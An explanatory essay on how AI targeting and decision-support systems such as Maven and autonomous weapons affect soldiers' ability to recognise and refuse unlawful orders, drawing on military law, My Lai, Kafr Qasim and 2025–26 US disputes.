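# Human refusal of unlawful orders when AI is part of the military chain of command

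## The question and the chain of command behind it

A military order usually passes through many people before anyone fires a weapon. A leader who wants to use an army unlawfully, for example to shoot demonstrators or arrest a parliament, needs those people to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. The possibility of refusal is a check on whoever commands the army, though a less formal one than a court or an election. Militaries have begun to put artificial intelligence (AI) into this chain. Software proposes targets, drafts and routes orders, and in some weapons selects and attacks a target by itself. Whether refusal still restrains a leader depends on which people the software replaces and on what the remaining people can see and do.

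An unlawful order is one that the law does not allow the superior to give or the subordinate to carry out. An operator here means anyone whose action or approval an order passes through, such as an intelligence analyst, legal adviser, pilot or commander.

### One strike, step by step

Suppose a president wants an air strike on a two-storey building in a provincial city. The stated reason is that an armed group runs its command post there, but the president knows the building is the office of an opposition party. American doctrine gives a fair picture of the people he would need to carry out the strike, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) assigns each task to a particular officer or staff. Its six-phase cycle runs from the commander's guidance to the assessment of the damage, and some steps can happen at the same time.

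The joint force commander, who leads all the services in an operation, first issues guidance on which targets matter most, how the staff must identify them, and who may validate targets or approve the target list on the commander's behalf. On the intelligence staff, an analyst then ties the building to the armed group, and a targeteer, a specialist in analysing targets, works out what the building does for the enemy and what a strike on it would achieve. Under the doctrine, a building matters only for what it contributes to the enemy, so at this stage somebody has to write the president's lie into the target folder or accept it there.

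A component commander, who heads the operation's air or land forces, next nominates the building for the joint target list. Civil-affairs staff identify civilians and protected sites that the strike could harm. The staff judge advocate, the commander's lawyer, gives an opinion on the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the standing limits on when the force may shoot. The lawyer only advises, so an objection stops the strike only if the commander heeds it or someone further along learns of it and acts on it.

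Planners compare the weapons available, and the commander, or an officer with delegated authority, approves the prioritized list. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* classes a target as "sensitive" when the likely harm to civilians or the political consequences cross a threshold for notifying national authorities. After approval, the air staff adds the building to the air tasking order, which assigns targets to flying units. A wing plans the mission, a crew flies it and releases the bomb, and analysts then assess the result.

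That makes at least nine posts, and their holders know different things. The analyst knows how weak the evidence is but may not know whether the strike will ever happen. The pilot knows exactly when it will happen but has little more than coordinates and a description. A post is necessary if the order cannot be carried out unless its holder acts. The pilot's post is necessary because somebody has to fly the aircraft, but the lawyer's is not, because a commander can overrule the lawyer. Even so, a particular pilot can be replaced if another one is available.

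All this describes deliberate targeting, which applies when there is time to put a target into the tasking order. When a target turns up too late for that, the military uses dynamic targeting, normally within the current 24-hour period. This leaves far less time for the same kinds of judgement.

### Where software enters

AI can advise the people in this chain through decision-support systems, which analyse data and recommend targets or actions to a person who decides. Such a system might flag the party office as a probable command post because certain telephones have been there. A person still holds every post in the chain and can refuse. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), an essay from the US National Defense University, describes human judgement at this level as "active, visible, and attributable". But Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?* warns that the same kind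 of tool, by ranking some targets above others and showing only certain options, can leave a commander "nominally in charge" of a decision that the software has largely shaped. The officer can still refuse, but may no longer see the reason to do so.

Software can also assign orders and pass them on. It ranks the nominated targets, pairs each with an aircraft, drafts the tasking and sends it to the unit. Staff officers who once did this by hand could have questioned a target or set its folder aside. Now they either leave the chain or stay to approve what the software has queued. Annett and Giordano describe a similar shift from decision-maker to supervisor, in which the system filters and orders the choices before a person sees them and the pace leaves little time for reflection. Such systems appeal to militaries because they are fast. Russia's Svod system, according to Project Ploughshares,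 merges reports from drones, sensors and reconnaissance into one picture for commanders and forward units, so that less time passes between detecting a target and firing at it.

The third possibility is that the machine carries out the order. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. There is no pilot to refuse, and the remaining human authority lies with the people who design the weapon, program it and authorise its use. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorts weapons into three categories that people still use. A weapon with a human "in the loop" attacks only on a human command; one with a human "on the loop" attacks while someone supervises and can override it; one with a human "out of the loop" needs no human involvement. The report counts an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision is too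 slight to matter. Its example is C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, whose operators had about half a second to overrule it. That may be tolerable when the target is a mortar round, but it gives an operator very little chance to refuse an unlawful order.

Interpretations differ on how much human involvement American policy requires. Annett and Giordano read the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons as requiring a human role in every engagement. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University, quoted in Salon's *Hegseth threatens Anthropic over killer AI limits*, described a looser duty to keep "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the deployment of such weapons. Under that wording, an officer who decides to launch a swarm might satisfy the policy even if nobody chooses the individual targets.

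An AI-mediated order is an order that software has proposed, drafted, assigned, passed on or partly carried out, before or after a human approves it. One strike can be AI-mediated in several of these ways.

### Maven in late 2026

The Maven Smart System is the best-documented current example. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in April 2017 and first ran with Google, using image-recognition software to sort surveillance data. The data company Palantir later took over the project, according to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*. The plan was still modest by present standards in May 2024, when *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported a five-year contract to bring the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands.

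Maven had about 50,000 users by January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a senior Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The growth came with Operation Epic Fury, the American war against Iran. In March the deputy defense secretary ordered the department to make Maven a program of record, a permanent program with its own place in the budget, before the fiscal year ended. On 1 October a new licence opened it to every command in the Marine Corps, including the reserves (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Other countries are buying it too. At the end of November, Adamowski (2026) reported Poland's contract in *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*. TechRadar's *Palantir signs another major government defense deal* puts the contract at about $300 million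 over five years, with access for every branch and command structure of the Polish forces.

Maven gathers intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps into one interface. Users can identify targets, weigh responses and track the outcome without changing systems, according to *Cameron Stanley*, ExecutiveGov's article on the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Most of these functions are advisory, but a platform that holds the target, the options and the result in one place is also well suited to passing on orders. Stanley has spoken of a "golden thread" from sensor data to decision. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports Stanley's estimate that Maven had already replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. None of these officials describes Maven as releasing weapons on its own.

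The figures for Maven's speed are the most relevant to refusal. Terrill cites officials who say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran in the first 96 hours, or about 21 an hour. Harper reports that Stanley gave a total of 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. If a lawyer spent half an hour on each of those, legal review would take about 170 hours of work a day, the full shifts of more than twenty lawyers. The officials were promoting the system and did not disclose how much human review each target received, so the figures establish the pace of the campaign but not the quality of anyone's judgement in it.

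US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, offers a more routine example. One tool built inside Maven gives its commander a summary of the past day in about 15 seconds. An official said this used to take four to five hours of staff time. *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*, published by The Vanguard USA, relies on a single interview, and nobody has independently verified the saving. If the official is right, people used to spend those hours reading the underlying reports. Nobody designed that reading as a safeguard, but it gave them a chance to notice something wrong in the reports.

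### Refusal, mutiny and coup

Refusal means not carrying out an order because one judges it wrong or unlawful. In the case of the party office, the pilot refuses openly by telling her squadron commander that she will not fly the mission. Passive non-compliance is refusal without saying so, as when the targeteer keeps sending the folder back for better or newer imagery until the people in the building have gone home. This is safer for the targeteer because a superior cannot easily distinguish it from caution or incompetence. Colleagues cannot easily distinguish it either, so it is less likely to encourage them to refuse too.

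Mutiny is collective refusal of, or resistance to, military authority. If the pilots of the squadron agree among themselves that none of them will take off, they have mutinied, even if each could lawfully have refused alone. A coup aims at the government itself, as when Chile's armed forces overthrew the president in September 1973. People who distrust military refusal often have coups in mind, but a coup also depends on soldiers following orders. Its leaders need soldiers to occupy the ministries and broadcasting stations, and a soldier who refuses to do so is protecting the constitution by the same means as the pilot.

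### The argument from refusal

The worry that machines would remove this check is older than the present systems. When Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic wrote *Losing Humanity*, fully autonomous weapons did not exist, and some experts expected them in 20 to 30 years. *Losing Humanity* is mostly about the laws of war, but in a short passage on emotion it argues that such weapons would suit autocrats perfectly. It says that "even the most hardened troops can eventually turn on their leader" if he orders them to fire on their own people, and that a leader with robots would not have to fear this. The passage cites no case in which troops did so. It also concedes that robots would lack the rage and panic that sometimes lead soldiers to kill civilians.

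The report helped start a campaign. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* recounts that in 2013 a coalition of civil society groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a UN special rapporteur called for national moratoria, and 117 states agreed to hold a meeting of experts on the weapons. The Belfer Center notes that no global agreement on military AI has followed, only overlapping and non-binding frameworks.

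Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, brought the argument to a much wider public. In an interview that New Savanna's *Claude's constitution and other matters AI* (2026) dates to 12 February 2026, Ross Douthat of the New York Times asked him what would keep AI from becoming a tool of authoritarian takeover inside a democracy. Amodei answered that he worried about swarms of autonomous drones. Salon quotes him as saying that constitutional protections in the military depend on there being "humans who would, we hope, disobey illegal orders". With fully autonomous weapons, he said, those protections may be missing. Fully autonomous drone swarms were among the uses that Anthropic refused to support in its dispute with the Pentagon that month.

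The two versions share a conclusion but not a mechanism. The soldier in the 2012 report holds fire out of sympathy with the people in front of the gun. Amodei's soldier disobeys because the order is illegal. A soldier who despises the victims may still obey the law, and one who cares nothing for the law may still be unable to shoot a neighbour, so an army could keep one restraint and lose the other. Both versions also leave most of the steps unstated. Written out, the argument needs four premises:

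1. Operators can recognise an unlawful order.
2. Enough of them are willing to refuse it.
3. Their refusals spread to others or fall on necessary posts.
4. The leader cannot replace the people who refuse.

If all four hold, refusal limits what a leader can order. The strike on the party office shows how any one of them can fail while the others hold. The pilot may believe the folder. The lawyer may doubt it but worry about the career consequences of objecting. One pilot out of forty may refuse without the other thirty-nine hearing of it. Or the whole squadron may refuse, and the president sends drones instead. Human Rights Watch and Amodei were both concerned with that last case, in which a machine replaces the person who refused. A system like Maven, which leaves people in the chain, mainly makes the first premise less likely to hold, because it shapes what they know about the target. It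 also affects the third to some extent, because it can reduce the number of people needed to carry out an order.

The conclusion also covers orders that nobody gives. Human Rights Watch wrote about a leader's fear of his troops, and a president who expects his air force to refuse a strike may never order it. Orders prevented this way leave almost no record, so the refusals that historians can study come mostly from cases where the leader expected obedience.

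## What makes an order unlawful

American, Israeli and international law broadly share a test for recognising an unlawful order. It grew out of massacres in which soldiers shot unarmed people standing in front of them, and it gives much less guidance about a target that an officer knows only from a folder or a screen.

### The duty to obey and where it ends

The American rules come mainly from the Uniform Code of Military Justice, a federal statute, and the Manual for Courts-Martial, which explains how military courts apply it. The Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025) collects both for lawyers whose clients doubt an order. Under Article 90 of the code, a service member who willfully disobeys a lawful command from a superior commissioned officer can receive five years' confinement, or death in time of war. Refusing an unlawful command is not a crime under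 this article.

American military law has no exact definition of an unlawful order, according to Maurer (2026) in *Congress Must Define ‘Unlawful Order’ Under Military Law*. A soldier who refuses an order carries the risk of being wrong about whether it is unlawful. A court may infer that any order to perform a military duty is lawful, and whoever disobeys it does so "at the subordinate's peril". The inference does not apply to a "patently illegal" order, such as one to commit a crime. In other cases, the judge asks whether the officer had authority to give the order, whether it related to military duty, and whether it conflicted with the legal rights of the person who received it. The judge does this at trial, long after the soldier had to decide whether to obey.

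The Pentagon's Law of War Manual requires members of the armed forces to refuse an order to violate the law of war if the order is clearly illegal or they know it is illegal. Its examples are orders to fire on shipwrecked people and to kill defenceless prisoners. But the duty is limited when the subordinate "is not competent to evaluate" whether anyone has broken the rule, and subordinates need not screen the orders they receive for questionable points of law.

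A soldier who commits a crime by obeying an unlawful order may plead superior orders as a defense. Under Rule 916(d) of the Manual for Courts-Martial, the defense fails if the soldier knew the order was unlawful or if "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. An order that such a person would know to be unlawful is manifestly unlawful.

| The order is | If the soldier obeys | If the soldier refuses |
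|---|---|---|
| Lawful | No offence | Up to five years' confinement, or death in wartime |
| Unlawful, but not obviously | Superior orders is a defence, unless he knew | No offence, if the judge later agrees that it was unlawful |
| Manifestly unlawful | Guilty of the crime he carried out | No offence |

In doubtful cases these rules favour obedience. Suppose a pilot thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that a judge would find her order unlawful, though not obviously so. If she obeys, the defence will probably protect her, because she strongly suspects that the order is unlawful but does not know it. If she refuses, she takes a 30 per cent risk of conviction.

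Lawyers disagree about how binding the duty to refuse is. Ford (2017), in *When Can a Soldier Disobey an Order?*, argues that a soldier who obeyed an order to torture a prisoner could be charged with dereliction of duty. Maurer reads the code as setting no criminal penalty for failing to disobey, which leaves only a strong professional norm. The disagreement matters little for the torturer, since prosecutors can charge the torture itself. It matters more for someone whose contribution is small, such as a clerk who forwards a target folder he suspects is false.

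People who refuse orders together face a further danger. Under Article 94, refusing in concert with the intent to override lawful military authority is mutiny, which is punishable by death even in peacetime. Anyone who knows of a mutiny and does not report it also commits a crime. A squadron that refused to bomb the party office could argue that the order had no lawful authority, but its members would learn only afterwards whether a court agreed. Passive non-compliance is also legally safer, because Article 90 requires intentional defiance. If prosecutors could not prove that the targeteer was stalling on purpose, they would have to settle for a lesser charge such as negligent dereliction, which in most cases carries a maximum of three months' confinement.

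### Superior orders after Nuremberg

The Nuremberg tribunal, which tried the leaders of Nazi Germany in 1945 and 1946, worked under a stricter rule. Its charter allowed the judges to treat superior orders as a reason for a lighter sentence, but not as a defence. The judges added that the real test was whether a "moral choice" had been possible. That rule suited ministers and generals who had known what they were doing, but it would punish a private with partial information for honest mistakes about the law.

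The Rome Statute of 1998, which set up the International Criminal Court, restored some protection for soldiers who follow orders. Under Article 33, superior orders excuse a defendant only if he had a legal obligation to obey, he did not know that the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, so in practice the defence is available only for war crimes.

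The best-known image of manifest illegality comes from an Israeli trial over the killings at Kafr Qasim. On 29 October 1956, at the start of the Suez war, commanders brought forward a curfew on Arab villages in Israel to five in the afternoon, while many villagers were still at work and could not hear of the change. A Border Police battalion commander had told his officers to shoot anyone found outside. At Kafr Qasim the police killed 49 people, most of them on their way home. A military court convicted eight of the policemen in 1958, and Judge Benjamin Halevy wrote that a "black flag" flies over a manifestly unlawful order. The illegality had to be plain to any soldier's eye and conscience, not only to a lawyer.

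Officers at some neighbouring villages had the same order but let the late workers through. They did not need legal training to see what was wrong with it, because it would have required them to shoot farm labourers coming up the road. The eight men convicted over the shootings were punished lightly, and all were free by 1960.

### My Lai

The American test case came twelve years after Kafr Qasim. On 16 March 1968 an infantry company entered My Lai, a hamlet in South Vietnam, expecting to fight the Viet Cong. It met no resistance and found mostly women, children and old men. Lieutenant William Calley, who led one of the platoons, had his men round up villagers, herd them into a ditch and shoot them. Other platoons also killed villagers, and estimates of the dead across the hamlet range from about 350 to 500. According to Ford, members of the unit later said the massacre was revenge for the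 enemy's recent killing of a popular sergeant.

At his court-martial, Calley said that he had followed orders. He testified that his company commander, Captain Ernest Medina, had told him to kill "every living thing" because only Viet Cong remained there. He also testified that when he radioed that he was holding a large number of unarmed civilians, Medina replied "waste them". Medina denied giving these orders, and another court-martial later acquitted him.

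Calley's conviction did not depend on whether he or Medina was lying about the order. If Medina gave no such order, Calley had no order to cite as a defense. If he did, carrying it out was still murder, because the people in the ditch were unarmed captives under guard, and killing captives is murder even when they are enemy fighters. Calley therefore could not defend himself by claiming he believed the villagers were Viet Cong.

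Calley's lawyers argued on appeal that the standard of "ordinary sense and understanding" was unfair to a soldier who had less sense and understanding than most people. The appeal court answered that the most ignorant man in the US Army in Vietnam would have known he could not kill people who were "demonstrably unable to defend themselves". One judge dissented, preferring the more lenient standard of a person of the "commonest understanding". The court-martial had sentenced Calley to life in 1971 for murdering at least 22 people, but he served only about three and a half years, mostly under house arrest.

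Warrant Officer Hugh Thompson was flying a scout helicopter over the hamlet that morning. He and his crewmen, Glenn Andreotta and Lawrence Colburn, saw bodies in the ditch and landed to ask the soldiers to help the survivors. Calley told him to mind his own business. When Thompson later saw soldiers advancing on villagers hiding in a bunker, he landed between them and told his crew to fire on the Americans if they fired on the villagers. He persuaded about ten villagers to leave the bunker and had other helicopters fly them to safety. Andreotta pulled a living child from the ditch. Thompson then reported the killing to his superiors, and an order to stop it reached the troops.

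Nobody had ordered Thompson to kill anyone, so strictly speaking he had no order to refuse. A few of Calley's own men did refuse to shoot, but the killing went on because there were too few of them and others killed the villagers in their place. My Lai satisfies the first of the four premises about as well as any case could, because everyone at the ditch could see who was in it.

### Orders between the extremes

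Most doubtful orders are less obviously unlawful than the order to shoot villagers at My Lai. At Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American guards abused detainees, Lieutenant General Ricardo Sanchez had authorised the use of dogs, sleep deprivation and extreme temperatures in interrogations. Ford considers this an illegal order, because the Army's interrogation manual permitted none of these methods. But its illegality was harder to see, since it came in writing from the commander of all US forces in Iraq. Some of the guards pleaded superior orders, and none succeeded. Much of the abuse went well beyond what Sanchez had approved. For the rest, Ford argues that soldiers on detainee duty would have been expected to know the detainee rules. By the same reasoning, a court might expect an analyst who works with targeting software all day to know its common errors, even though an infantryman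 would not.

Other orders are unlawful only because the operation they serve is unlawful. In 1995 Michael New, an Army medic, refused to wear United Nations insignia for a peacekeeping mission in Macedonia that he considered illegal. A court-martial convicted him and gave him a bad-conduct discharge. In *United States v. New* (2001) the highest military court upheld the conviction. The court presumed that the order to wear the uniform was lawful, and it treated the legality of the deployment as a political question that courts do not decide. New tried again in the civilian courts and lost in 2006.

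A military judge applied the same reasoning to Lieutenant Ehren Watada, who refused to go to Iraq in 2006 because he believed the war was illegal. The judge did not let him argue that it was. Captain Nathan Michael Smith obeyed his orders to deploy against the Islamic State but sued over their legality in 2016, and a judge dismissed the case. Nohle explains these outcomes in *Reforming Military Obedience*. Legal limits on a government's use of force protect peace, democracy and human dignity, but a soldier judging an order may consider little beyond human dignity, which is protected by rules such as the ban on killing captives. She asks whether American soldiers could have a duty to invade Greenland, the territory of a NATO ally, if the president ordered it. Under current case law they might, as long as each separate order, such as to board an aircraft or hold an airfield, was unobjectionable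 in itself.

This gap matters when a leader tries to seize power, because a coup consists largely of ordinary tasks. An order to guard a television station or close a road is usually lawful. It becomes part of a coup only because of a plan that the soldiers carrying it out may not know about.

A lawful order may also be wrong. The law of war allows an attack that will kill civilians if the expected harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage. Ford writes that if the commander's judgement on this is reasonable, his subordinates must carry out the strike even if they would have judged differently. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, conscience, religion and personal philosophy likewise do not excuse disobeying a lawful order. Yet Army doctrine, quoted by Maurer, instructs soldiers to disobey an order that is "unlawful or immoral". A soldier who followed the doctrine and refused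 a lawful but immoral order would have no defence at trial.

### The American dispute of 2025–26

On 2 September 2025, American forces attacked a boat in the Caribbean that the administration accused of smuggling drugs. The first strike left two survivors, and a second killed them. In late November, CNN and the Washington Post reported that Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, had ordered the force to leave nobody alive. Admiral Frank Bradley, who commanded the mission, later denied receiving such an order, according to lawmakers who heard him.

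The Law of War Manual gives firing on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order, and Maurer concludes that nobody should have obeyed an order to kill the survivors. Admiral Bradley's defence was that he and his legal adviser judged that the two men were trying to continue their drug run, according to defence officials quoted in AllSides' *Survivors of Boat Strike Were Actively Continuing Drug Mission* (2025). A source told ABC News (2025) that the men had climbed back onto the boat, were salvaging drugs, and might have been in contact with other boats, so that they were "still in the fight". Salvaging drugs does not look like fighting, and some members of Congress suspected a war crime. But a drone operator who heard only the admiral's description would have thought the men were combatants rather than shipwrecked. Subordinates cannot reliably apply even the manual's clearest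 rule if they have to get the facts from the person who wants the strike.

The campaign as a whole raises Nohle's problem. Maurer counts at least 35 boat strikes in 2025 and reports that most expert commentators thought them illegal. He also argues that nothing in the Manual for Courts-Martial would have shown a drone operator that the order to strike was unlawful, because it came down the chain of command, related to a military mission, and did not violate the operator's own rights. One reason to presume orders lawful is that military lawyers have reviewed them. But Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in February 2025 and then called them potential "roadblocks", and the administration carried out the strikes despite objections from senior military lawyers.

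Six Democratic members of Congress, all military or intelligence veterans, posted a video on 18 November urging troops not to obey illegal orders, but did not name any. "Our laws are clear," said Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain. President Trump accused the six of sedition "punishable by DEATH", according to Military Times' *Pentagon appeals order blocking Sen. Kelly’s punishment for unlawful orders video* (2026). Hegseth censured Kelly on 5 January 2026 and began proceedings that could have cut his retired rank and pay.

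The courts have sided with Kelly so far. A grand jury in Washington declined to indict the lawmakers, and on 12 February Judge Richard Leon blocked Kelly's punishment as a violation of his right to free speech. The Pentagon appealed, and at the hearing on 7 May two of the three judges were openly sceptical of its case. *Appeals court appears poised to reject Hegseth’s bid to punish Mark Kelly* (Cole, 2026) reports that one of them, Florence Pan, called the right to disobey illegal orders "a textbook example" of what the service academies teach. The injunction was still in force in mid-September, when RadarOnline's *Pete Hegseth Blocked From Punishing Mark Kelly Over Military Speech* (2026) described the appeal as unresolved.

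The dispute is about what a retired officer may say, so the judges have not had to decide whether any particular order was illegal. Kelly was right that the law allows refusing illegal orders, but his claim that the law is clear is true only in extreme cases. His success offers serving officers limited reassurance, because Judge Leon relied on Kelly being retired.

### Orders that come through software

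An order must come from a person. Article 90 applies only if the accused knew that the issuer was a superior commissioned officer, and the provision on other orders in Article 92 refers to orders from "a member of the armed forces". Software is neither, so if Maven ranks the party office first and a targeteer moves it to the bottom of the list, she has not disobeyed anyone. A recommendation also lacks what the manual calls a "specific mandate" to do or not to do something.

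The recommendation becomes an order once an officer adopts it. Under the manual, an order's form and means of transmission do not matter as long as the recipient can understand it, so a line in an automatically drafted tasking order binds a crew just as a spoken command does. A standing instruction to attack whatever appears in the queue is more troubling because no officer has chosen the party office as a target, yet a crew that skips it may be violating a general order or neglecting a duty created by a standard operating procedure. The crew might not know which officer, if any, had approved the target. That could rule out a charge under Article 90, but Article 92 would still allow up to two years' confinement for disobeying the general order.

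With an autonomous weapon, the last person to receive an order is whoever activates it, perhaps hours before it selects a target. Nohle recalls that Christof Heyns, then a UN expert on unlawful killings, objected to such weapons partly because robots cannot tell legal from illegal orders.

Whether an order is manifestly unlawful depends on knowledge of both the rule and the facts. Calley's appeal was about the rule, and the court could dismiss it easily because the facts were in front of him. With an AI-mediated order, the operator usually knows the rule that one may not bomb civilians, but lacks the facts. Suppose the screen shows the party office with a score of 87 out of 100 and no reasons. The score may rest on intercepted commands to fighters or merely on the telephones of party members. Even if the score were perfectly calibrated, 13 of every 100 buildings with that score would not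 be command posts, and the crew could not tell whether they were about to hit one of those 13. A person of ordinary sense would not know that this order was unlawful. Someone who honestly believes that he is bombing a command post generally lacks the intent that the crime of attacking civilians requires, and so may not need the defence of superior orders at all.

Software can hide other warning signs. The legal scholar Mark Osiel, whom Maurer cites, holds that an order's moral gravity, its procedural irregularity and the clarity of the rule against it together make its illegality obvious. A false target that passes through the same fields and approvals as a genuine one shows no procedural irregularity. Maurer adds, from his own experience as an officer and military lawyer, that subordinates are less likely to question an order if it looks routine and comes from a high-ranking person they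 trust. He knows of no study that has tested this. If he is right, subordinates may be less likely to question orders from a system that issues hundreds of similar taskings a day, because almost any one of them will look routine.

Instructions for using the software can still be manifestly unlawful. An officer who told his staff to approve every target without reviewing it, or to attack buildings with a score of 5, would be ordering them to disregard the difference between civilians and fighters. The staff could recognize this without seeing the evidence on any particular building.

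In *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness*, the Australian legal scholar Brendan Walker-Munro argues that the duty to disobey still applies when militaries use autonomous systems, but changes in form. Australian law, like American law, presumes that orders are lawful and excuses obedience to an unlawful order if the person did not know, and "could not reasonably be expected to have known", that it was unlawful. Soldiers must also seek clarification of ambiguous orders. Walker-Munro derives a duty of inquiry from this. He argues that military personnel should learn how a system produces its recommendations, and that commanders should check its output against other sources, such as ground or satellite surveillance, before they issue an order. Nobody should let the system decide alone, and its past reliability does not guarantee future performance.

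Questioning orders is a sensible guard against faulty software, but it takes time. Walker-Munro accepts that the law can expect less questioning in an emergency. American officials reported a rate of 21 targets an hour for the first days of the Iran campaign. At that rate, a single reviewer would have had less than three minutes for each target, too little to send a drone for a second look.

It protects less well against a dishonest leader. Walker-Munro compares trust in these systems to trust in an aircraft's autopilot, which passengers accept without understanding it because it has proved reliable. But passengers worry that the autopilot will malfunction, not that the airline has set it to fly somewhere else. The software that flags the party office may be working perfectly on false information from the president's staff. Satellite pictures would confirm that the building exists and that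 people go in and out, which is true of both a command post and a party headquarters. Asking who supplied the intelligence and whether anyone else can corroborate it might expose the lie, but a pilot seldom has the access to do that.

The Australian test also gives commanders little reason to provide such access. The less an operator can find out, the less a court can reasonably expect him to have known, so an opaque system protects the people who act on its output. Training would partly change this. If an armed force taught its operators to demand the reasons behind a score and gave them a way to get those reasons, a court could hold an operator to that standard, and approving a target without checking it would be harder to excuse.

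## Recognising an unlawful order that comes through software

The argument from refusal assumes that an operator can tell when an order is unlawful. At My Lai, soldiers could see that the people they were ordered to shoot were unarmed civilians. When a similar order arrives through software, operators may not recognise that it is unlawful because they handle only part of the work, cannot see the grounds for a recommendation, have only seconds to decide, or trust the machine more than their own judgment. These problems often occur together but need different remedies, since extra time, for example, does not help an officer who has no evidence to examine.

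### Divided tasks

Armies divided up their work long before they had computers, and in the strike on the party office the analyst and the pilot already knew different things. But a targeteer who compiled the folder by hand had to read the telephone evidence, the imagery and the list of nearby civilians, and could notice if they did not fit together.

Suppose software now builds the folder. One analyst confirms that the same eleven telephones meet in the building every week, without knowing whose they are. Another matches telephone numbers to names and finds several party officials, without knowing why anyone wants the names. An imagery specialist sees no weapons going in, which is common enough at a command post. A planner notices that the strike falls two days before an election but knows nothing about the building. Anyone who had all four facts would be suspicious, but each person has only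 one, and they may never have a reason to talk to each other.

Software can let an officer with full access see more of a planned strike than anyone could on paper. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame* describes how Maven's users can plan a strike by clicking, dragging and dropping. But the command sets the permissions that determine how much each user sees. A leader with something to hide would keep those permissions narrow, and could cite ordinary secrecy rules as the reason.

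### Hidden reasons

An officer who sees the whole plan may still not know why the system proposed the target. Arab News lists four systems that Israeli forces have reportedly used in Gaza: Habsora ("Gospel"), Lavender, Fire Factory and Where's Daddy. The systems search surveillance feeds, communications data and existing databases, then propose targets and recommend munitions and strike schedules. Suppose such a system proposes a man as a target because he often telephones a known fighter. He may be a fighter too, or the fighter's brother, doctor or landlord. An officer who sees only his name near the top of a list, without the reason, would not know what to check next.

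Language models can also hide reasons by rewriting what people wrote. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist quoted in Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*, says that this "washes away signals about who the author is" and so removes context that readers need to judge the material. A commander reading an analyst's own words might notice that she was less precise than usual, perhaps because someone had pressed her for a particular conclusion. A machine-written summary of her report would probably read as smoothly as all the others.

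An operator who asks how often the system is wrong about buildings like the party office might also find that nobody can tell him. An Anthropic official told Defense One that the company's chief worry was that it had not validated its model for compiling target lists. Its staff learned only afterwards that the military had used their tools to plan the January 2026 raid into Venezuela. A former senior official guessed that AI companies had one or two people on site, if any, to help the military's daily users.

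### Review in seconds

The average time available to review each target is the reviewers' total working time divided by the number of targets. Arab News reports that Israeli analysts went from producing about 50 targets a year to as many as 100 a day. At 100 a day, twenty reviewers on eight-hour shifts could still give each target 96 minutes, while two reviewers could give each less than ten. High output therefore does not prove that anyone rushed the review. But keeping up the old standard at that rate would take about 700 times as much reviewing, and software that makes targets easy to produce does not also make them easy to check.

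The claim that reviews lasted only seconds comes from testimony and is disputed. In 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 published an investigation of Lavender based on interviews with unnamed intelligence officers. One of them said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. The Israeli army rejected this account and said its analysts examine each target independently. Batt, a lawyer at an advocacy group, repeats the allegation in *The Problem with AI in War is Much Bigger Than Anthropic’s Fight* (2026) and cites a calculation that Israel bombed two targets a minute at the height of the campaign. That rate does not show how long anyone spent reviewing a target.

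If the officer's account is accurate, the check could catch a case where the system had confused a man with his wife, but every civilian man would pass it, so the officer could not have told a lawful target from an unlawful one. But he would have known that he was not really checking, which made the procedure easier to recognise as unlawful than any individual strike.

Batt alleges that American forces approved targets in Iran in the same way. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to Arab News. Both statements could be true, because a person who approves a target in five seconds has still made the final decision. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to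 ensure human control.

The pressure tends to grow as a war goes on. The former senior military official quoted by Defense One said that a force works through its prepared target list in about two weeks, and commanders then demand new targets. They then have the least time to check the targets that nobody studied in peacetime.

### Deference to machines

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. It can mislead even an operator who has the complete file and enough time to read it. In 2003 the automated tracking and identification systems of American Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that involved friendly aircraft and killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to an error in an automated decision aid and partly to an established practice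 of defaulting to the automated settings.

Their own experiment tested how readily people change their minds on a military task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants completed ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly or wholly obscured aircraft. In most rounds an adviser then recommended an answer, and participants could switch to it. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an algorithm, whether it was well tested or still in training, and whether the recommendation was correct.

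Participants switched in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. This figure understates their deference because it includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with them and they had no reason to switch. If the adviser disagreed about half the time, they switched in close to half of the disagreements. Some switches corrected a mistake, so not all of them were automation bias. Participants switched most often for the human analyst when advisers were well tested, but more often for the algorithm when advisers were still in training.

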